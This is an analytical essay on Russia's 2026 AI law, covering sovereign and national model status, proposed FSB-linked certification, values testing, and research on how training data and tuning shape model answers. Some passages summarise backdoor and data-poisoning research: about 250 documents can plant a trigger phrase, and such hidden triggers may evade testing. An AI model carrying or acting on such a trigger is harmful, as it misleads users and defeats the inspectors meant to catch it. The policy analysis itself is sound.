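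Business FM reported that part of the market saw faults in the new version but preferred it to the old one. Linux.org.ru quotes an expert named Batulin who fears the by-laws more than the law itself, because having many of them would most burden small developers without the staff to comply.

### Does the law favour Sber and Yandex?

Kasperskaya said that the bill would stimulate the AI of only two companies, Sberbank (now called Sber) and Yandex. SecurityLab's unnamed sources said that Sber's model met the sovereign criteria and Yandex's met the national ones, which gives her claim some support. The law names neither company, but someone in the ministry very likely checked which categories they would fall into.

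Artem Karpov, operating director of ArchiTech AI, gave ComNews a more careful version of the complaint. He said that rules built around national foundation models strengthen the largest players, which already have the infrastructure, computing power and data, though he would not say that anyone wrote the law for particular companies. He noted that the Russian market also includes firms that build applications and help customers work safely with several providers. Firm.One, which takes a similar view based on competition law, thinks the high cost of entry, state support and reserved fields could lead the antimonopoly service to treat the favoured developers as dominant, and so forbid them to refuse access to data or discriminate between customers without good reason.

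Kasperskaya's complaint looks justified for sovereign models. Very few Russian companies can afford to train a large model from scratch, especially while graphics cards are scarce. Her complaint is weaker for national models. A small firm can take an open foreign model, train it further on rented machines in Russia and apply for the same status as Yandex, because the data centre must belong to a Russian entity but not necessarily to the developer. The firm might well rent the machines from Yandex or Sber, which both rent out computing.

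Small firms' prospects depend largely on how the government uses its power to reserve fields. They have a chance if it admits both sovereign and trusted models everywhere, but if it reserves the most valuable contracts for sovereign models, Sber may have those contracts almost to itself.

Certification also favours large companies, because a bank can pay for tests more easily than a start-up can. Kasperskaya does not address this. The consortium she proposes as a certifier includes AI developers, so firms could end up judging their competitors' products.

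### Two models under both standards

Suppose a Russian company designs and trains a model entirely by itself and keeps good records, but never has the model's security tested. A second company downloads an open Chinese model, trains it further on Russian text, and pays specialists to spend three months attacking it and fixing the flaws they find.

Under the law, the first model can become sovereign as soon as it passes the check on legality and values. It can then get state support and enter any reserved field. The second can never be sovereign, because Chinese engineers did the first and largest part of the work. It can probably become national, but this is uncertain. The Russian developer is supposed to determine both a model's parameters and its structure, and further training usually changes only the parameters. In its list of essential characteristics, the government will have to settle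 how much a firm must change. The three months of testing do not affect the model's status.

Under the working group's standard, the first model is legal to build and sell, but it is not trusted until the certifiers have examined it. The second can become trusted if it passes the test. Kasperskaya's description of the test does not rule out a foreign base, though FSB officials might reject one in practice. She does not explain in her post how trusted status relates to the restricted fields. Presumably a trusted model could be used in at least some of them, since the status would otherwise have little point.

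Her standard works better against a model that leaks data or gives dangerous advice, but it is less reliable against deliberate sabotage. Inspectors can read a program's source code, but they cannot work out everything a model will do from its billions of parameters, and a hidden instruction triggered by one rare phrase might never show up in testing. Inspectors also lack access to the Chinese model's training data, so a certificate would mean only that they had searched thoroughly and found no problems.

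The law's standard works better if the danger is losing the supplier. If the Chinese company stopped publishing new versions, the Russian firm might be unable to build a successor, and a certificate would not reduce that dependence. The May draft, which tested origin and trust separately, was closer to Kasperskaya's full argument than either the final law or the alternative she set against it.

### The certifiers

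If security testing decides which models schools and ministries can use, the testers will have a lot of power. In *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, Ignatov and Kerimi (2025) give reason to worry about the testers Kasperskaya chose. They examined eight conditions for AI sovereignty, including data, computing power, electricity and regulation. For each, they asked which agencies were in charge and how far the state treated it as a security matter, where a threat justifies exceptional measures. They found that the Russian approach gives extensive powers to security and law enforcement bodies. The FSB already shares responsibility for data governance and cybersecurity. The largest AI companies also answer to the state, Sber through a 50% state holding and Yandex through owners with state ties.

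Their evidence comes mostly from strategies, laws and press reports, so it shows who has authority better than it shows how they use it. It includes independent media reports that the social network VK handed over users' data after only a telephone call from the security agencies, although the law requires a court's permission. An agency that can get data this way is poorly placed to judge whether a model protects data. It also has a conflict of interest, because an intelligence service that finds a weakness in a widely used model can either have the developer fix it or keep quiet and exploit it.

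In her defence, there are few other candidates. FSTEC already certifies security products, the academy's institute has researchers who study software flaws, and a panel of several bodies is harder to pressure than one. She may also be thinking of the FSB's technical departments, whose specialists know the subject. But nothing in her description of the bill would stop the Second Service from taking over AI certification, as it took over the internet. Her own rule for suppliers, to ask whose orders they might have to follow, applies to certifiers too. She has not proposed an independent appeal or a duty to publish test results.

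Ignatov and Kerimi also expected security to win out over market interests in regulation, which in early 2025 was one of only two conditions that the state did not yet treat fully as a security matter. The 2026 law has so far gone the other way. The rules that companies opposed were removed from the text, as was certification by the security agencies. The FSB still has a say over training on federal data, according to SecurityLab's account of the June version, and the government can tighten the rules by decree. The forecast would have come true much sooner if Kasperskaya's bill had passed. The law does fit Ignatov and Kerimi's wider prediction that the state would consolidate its control over AI, since it favours Sber and Yandex, and the state has influence over both.

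## Training data, values and what a model says

The 2026 law omits the security certification that Kasperskaya wanted, but sovereign and national models must still pass a check on "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". She doubts that a model can have values at all. On 28 November 2026 she told Vesti that AI consists of mathematical models that form chains of words, images or program code. She said they understand nothing and have no more values than a calculator, although unlike a calculator they are not deterministic. If their output fits a set of values, she said, that is because people have put special filters on top, which "do not come from within".

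Vladimir Putin had said nearly the opposite a year earlier. In a speech to the Russian Geographical Society on 23 October 2025, reported by Kohanets in *Russia Bets on "Sovereign AI" to Guard Culture From Western Digital Influence*, he said that Russia could create sovereign models only by relying on its own culture, history, language and traditional values, and that copying Western technology would lead to "technological and ideological dependence". Kohanets writes for a Ukrainian outlet and quotes Putin in translation, so the exact wording deserves some caution.

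If Putin is right, Russian developers have to train models on Russian material from the start. Kasperskaya's view strongly suggests that a Russian company could instead take a foreign model, change the filters and get acceptable answers for much less money, though she did not draw that conclusion in the interview.

### Who gets the data, who picks the texts, who sets the answers

Complaints about foreign AI often mix up three separate issues: who receives the data users enter, what data the developer trained the model on, and who decides which answers the model may give. For example, a Russian hospital can run a downloaded Chinese model on its own server without sending patients' records to anyone in China, even though Chinese engineers chose the training texts.

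Whoever runs the service receives users' data, and sometimes it reaches others. Tau (2025), in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*, reported researchers' warning about code on the Chinese company's website. That July the Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, issued its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), which covers the company's applications, websites and web services. The Russian law addresses this risk by requiring such data to stay in Russia. Anton Konushin, a researcher at the AIRI institute and Moscow State University, told Vesti in September 2026 that the two categories are meant to determine which models people can use with sensitive data, such as personal and corporate records.

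Kasperskaya's 2018 warning about big data would easily apply to chatbots, since people tell them things that no torch app could collect. But she has made no known statement about what happens to chatbot users' data. This is a little surprising, because an employee who pastes a contract into a foreign chatbot causes the kind of leak that InfoWatch's software is meant to catch.

Kasperskaya has made no known statement on the choice of training data. *Will Eurasia (not including the EU) become a single digital ecosystem?*, an unsigned address that argues for Russian-Chinese cooperation, predicts that Western countries will shift their filtering from model tuning to dataset selection, removing "the Russian and Chinese pictures of the world". The speaker gives no evidence that anyone plans this, but such filtering could work, since a model is unlikely to reproduce a view that hardly appears in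 its training texts. The speaker also wants Russia and China to collect and label training data together, which would give Chinese institutions some of the influence that the speaker fears from the West.

Kasperskaya came closest to addressing who decides what a model may say when she said that people make the filters artificially, but she did not specify who those people should be.

### How a model comes to prefer some answers

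A developer starts with **pretraining**. The model reads an enormous amount of text, predicts the next word fragment, and adjusts its parameters after each batch to make the right continuation more likely. It learns which claims usually follow which, and how often writers praise or condemn a given person, even though nobody writes in an opinion about NATO or the family.

The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer **tunes** it by training it further on sample answers and rewarding the answers that human raters or other models prefer. Tuning changes the same parameters that pretraining set. The developer may then add filters in the narrow sense, meaning separate programs that check a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user.

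Kasperskaya's account fits these separate programs well. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it start to answer a question about Tiananmen Square and then delete what it had written. But people who downloaded the model and ran it without the app's filter still got refusals and official phrases, which came from the model's parameters. If "filters" includes tuning, as it may in a short interview for a general audience, then she is making the more interesting and testable claim that people choose a model's values deliberately and late in development.

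A ministry that buys a chatbot needs to know how it will answer questions, including ones nobody tried in advance. Whether the model "holds" a value the way a person does makes little difference to this.

### What the experiments show

Models from different parts of the world differ in how favourably they describe political figures. Buyl, Rogiers, Noels and colleagues reported this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, first published in 2024 and later expanded to 19 models and all six official languages of the United Nations. They asked each model to describe nearly 4,000 political figures, without mentioning any evaluation, and then had it rate how favourable its own description was. The same model's ratings also changed with the language of the question, and American models disagreed among themselves about figures associated with progressive values.

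The gap between regions, which Putin could cite, is weak evidence that training texts shape a model's values, because Chinese and American developers differ in both their texts and their tuning. The effect of language is better evidence for this view, since the model's parameters stay the same and only the body of writing it draws on changes. The split among American companies suggests that tuning matters. They all draw heavily on the English-language web, so their tuning choices probably explain a good part of the split.

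Feng, Park, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued pretraining two small models on left-wing, centrist or right-wing material from news sites and social media, then measured their responses to the 62 statements of a political compass test. The models shifted towards the politics of the new material, but mostly not far. Both models are tiny by current standards and the politics was American, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It also suggests that further training on new text does not easily shift what a model learned earlier, which gives some support to Putin's argument.

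The best test of tuning is *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), by Rager, Wendler, Gandhi and colleagues. They wrote the opening words of a model's reply so that it would go on to list subjects it avoids. On a model whose makers had published their safety data, the method found 31 of 36 forbidden topics within 1,000 prompts. The researchers then compared three versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, an American model. DeepSeek had tuned the second on the output of its own R1 model, and it showed signs of Chinese censorship, including answers that followed the Communist Party's line. The American company Perplexity had tuned the third to remove that censorship, and their test found that this had worked.

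Tuning therefore added Chinese political limits to an American model, and further tuning removed them. Perplexity said its tuning of R1 used about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics, a very small amount of training compared with pretraining. This supports Kasperskaya on what a model will refuse to discuss. But when Rager and colleagues tested a compressed copy of Perplexity's version, with the parameters stored less precisely, refusals in line with the party's position came back, so the tuning had suppressed the behaviour without fully erasing it.

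The experiments support Kasperskaya's view on subjects a developer can list in advance, and give Putin's more support on everything else. A company can tune a model's answers about Crimea in a few weeks. It is much harder to anticipate every passing judgment the model will make about a novelist or a strike, and the training texts probably matter more there. But Russian texts would not guarantee the values Putin has in mind, because dissidents, emigrants and many Ukrainians also write in Russian.

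### The rule on Russian data

The earlier version of the AI bill followed logic similar to Putin's. It would have allowed only Russian citizens to build sovereign and national models, and only on Russian data. Companies defended their estimate of 20–40% higher costs partly by saying, according to SecurityLab, that Russian developers rely on open datasets and that there is not enough openly available text in Russian.

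The estimate covers both rules together, so it does not show what the data rule alone would have cost. But Russian text is in short supply. In Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers start from, about 6% of pages are in Russian and more than 40% are in English. Programming manuals and scientific papers are even more heavily in English, and a model trained without them would be worse at work that has nothing to do with values. "Russian origin" would also have been awkward to apply to sources such as Russian-language Wikipedia, which is written by volunteers in many countries and hosted by an American foundation.

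The text of 22 June 2026 no longer contained the data rule, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's account in ComNews. The adopted law encourages the use of Russian material instead. Linux.org.ru quotes the law's copyright exemption for developers of sovereign and national models. They can train on a protected work if they obtained their copy lawfully, or if the work is public and no technical barrier restricts its analysis. Under the forum's interpretation, everyone else must use openly licensed material or negotiate with the rights holders. A company with sovereign or national status can therefore use a publisher's archive of Russian novels more easily than other companies can, and it can still add any amount of English material.

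### Testing for traditional values

The June text already included the values requirement, and the law kept it. A 2022 presidential decree lists Russia's traditional values, which include patriotism, strong families, historical memory, and human rights and freedoms. The law leaves the procedure for checking a model against such values to the government, which has been working on it since the summer.

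In August the radio station Govorit Moskva, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, reported a plan under which companies could use an independent testing laboratory with the digital ministry's approval. Business FM added that the procedure would be voluntary and that a favourable report would give companies access to state support, including public procurement. In practice, companies that need the state as a customer would have to go through it. In October Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that Tatyana Matveeva, who heads the presidential directorate for information technology, had told a forum that officials were still drafting the by-laws. On 30 November, two days after Kasperskaya's interview appeared, the television channel TV Rain found the ministry's draft rules on the government's portal for proposed regulations.

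The Linux.org.ru contributor found it odd that a law should require moral approval for a model's parameters, which are a set of numbers. A laboratory cannot tell from those numbers whether a model is patriotic, so it will almost certainly have to ask the model questions and grade the answers. This treats values as a matter of what the model says, as Kasperskaya does, and a developer who tunes a model for the likely questions has a good chance of passing. The requirement keeps Putin's language, but the law does not make a model's values depend on where its training data came from.

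Grading will be hard because patriotism and individual freedom are both on the list, and an answer about conscription may have to put one above the other. The results will also go out of date quickly. The compressed copy of Perplexity's model suggests that a change that looks purely technical can bring back answers the developer thought it had removed. Russian companies have a strong reason to compress their models, since smaller ones need fewer of the scarce graphics cards. A laboratory would have to test the exact copy that users will get, and retest it after every update.

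### What this means for training in Russia

If developers can add values late in training, giving a model a national character is a weak reason for Russia to pay for pretraining. The Kazakh researchers who adapted Llama used 150 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the 15 trillion that Meta reports for its Llama 3 models. According to the address on Eurasia, Russian developers who adapt DeepSeek's models get results comparable to those of models built from scratch, though the address cites no measurements. Further training of this kind can also improve a model's Russian and its knowledge of Russian law and literature. Some of what Putin asked for, such as AI that understands the language and "our cultural codes", is a matter of competence rather than values.

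The case for domestic training then has to rest on security or supply. Someone could use foreign training data to plant a flaw in a model. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. But the dropped rule would have done little to prevent this, since anyone who can post 250 pages on Russian websites could do the same to a model trained only on those sites. The law's reproducibility requirement for sovereign models is more useful against such attacks than a rule about where the texts come from.

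Supply is the better argument for domestic models, because retuning foreign ones would not help if their developers stopped publishing new models. Russia would then need people who know how to pretrain, and they need a project to practise on. This is a reason to keep at least one domestic programme going even if its models are worse than the Chinese ones, but not to make every ministry use them.

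Kasperskaya's view of filters also fits her older claim that makers keep control of a product after they sell it. The operator of an online chatbot can change its filter overnight, and users would notice only that the answers were different. Sber and DeepSeek could both do this, even if a laboratory had certified their chatbots the month before.
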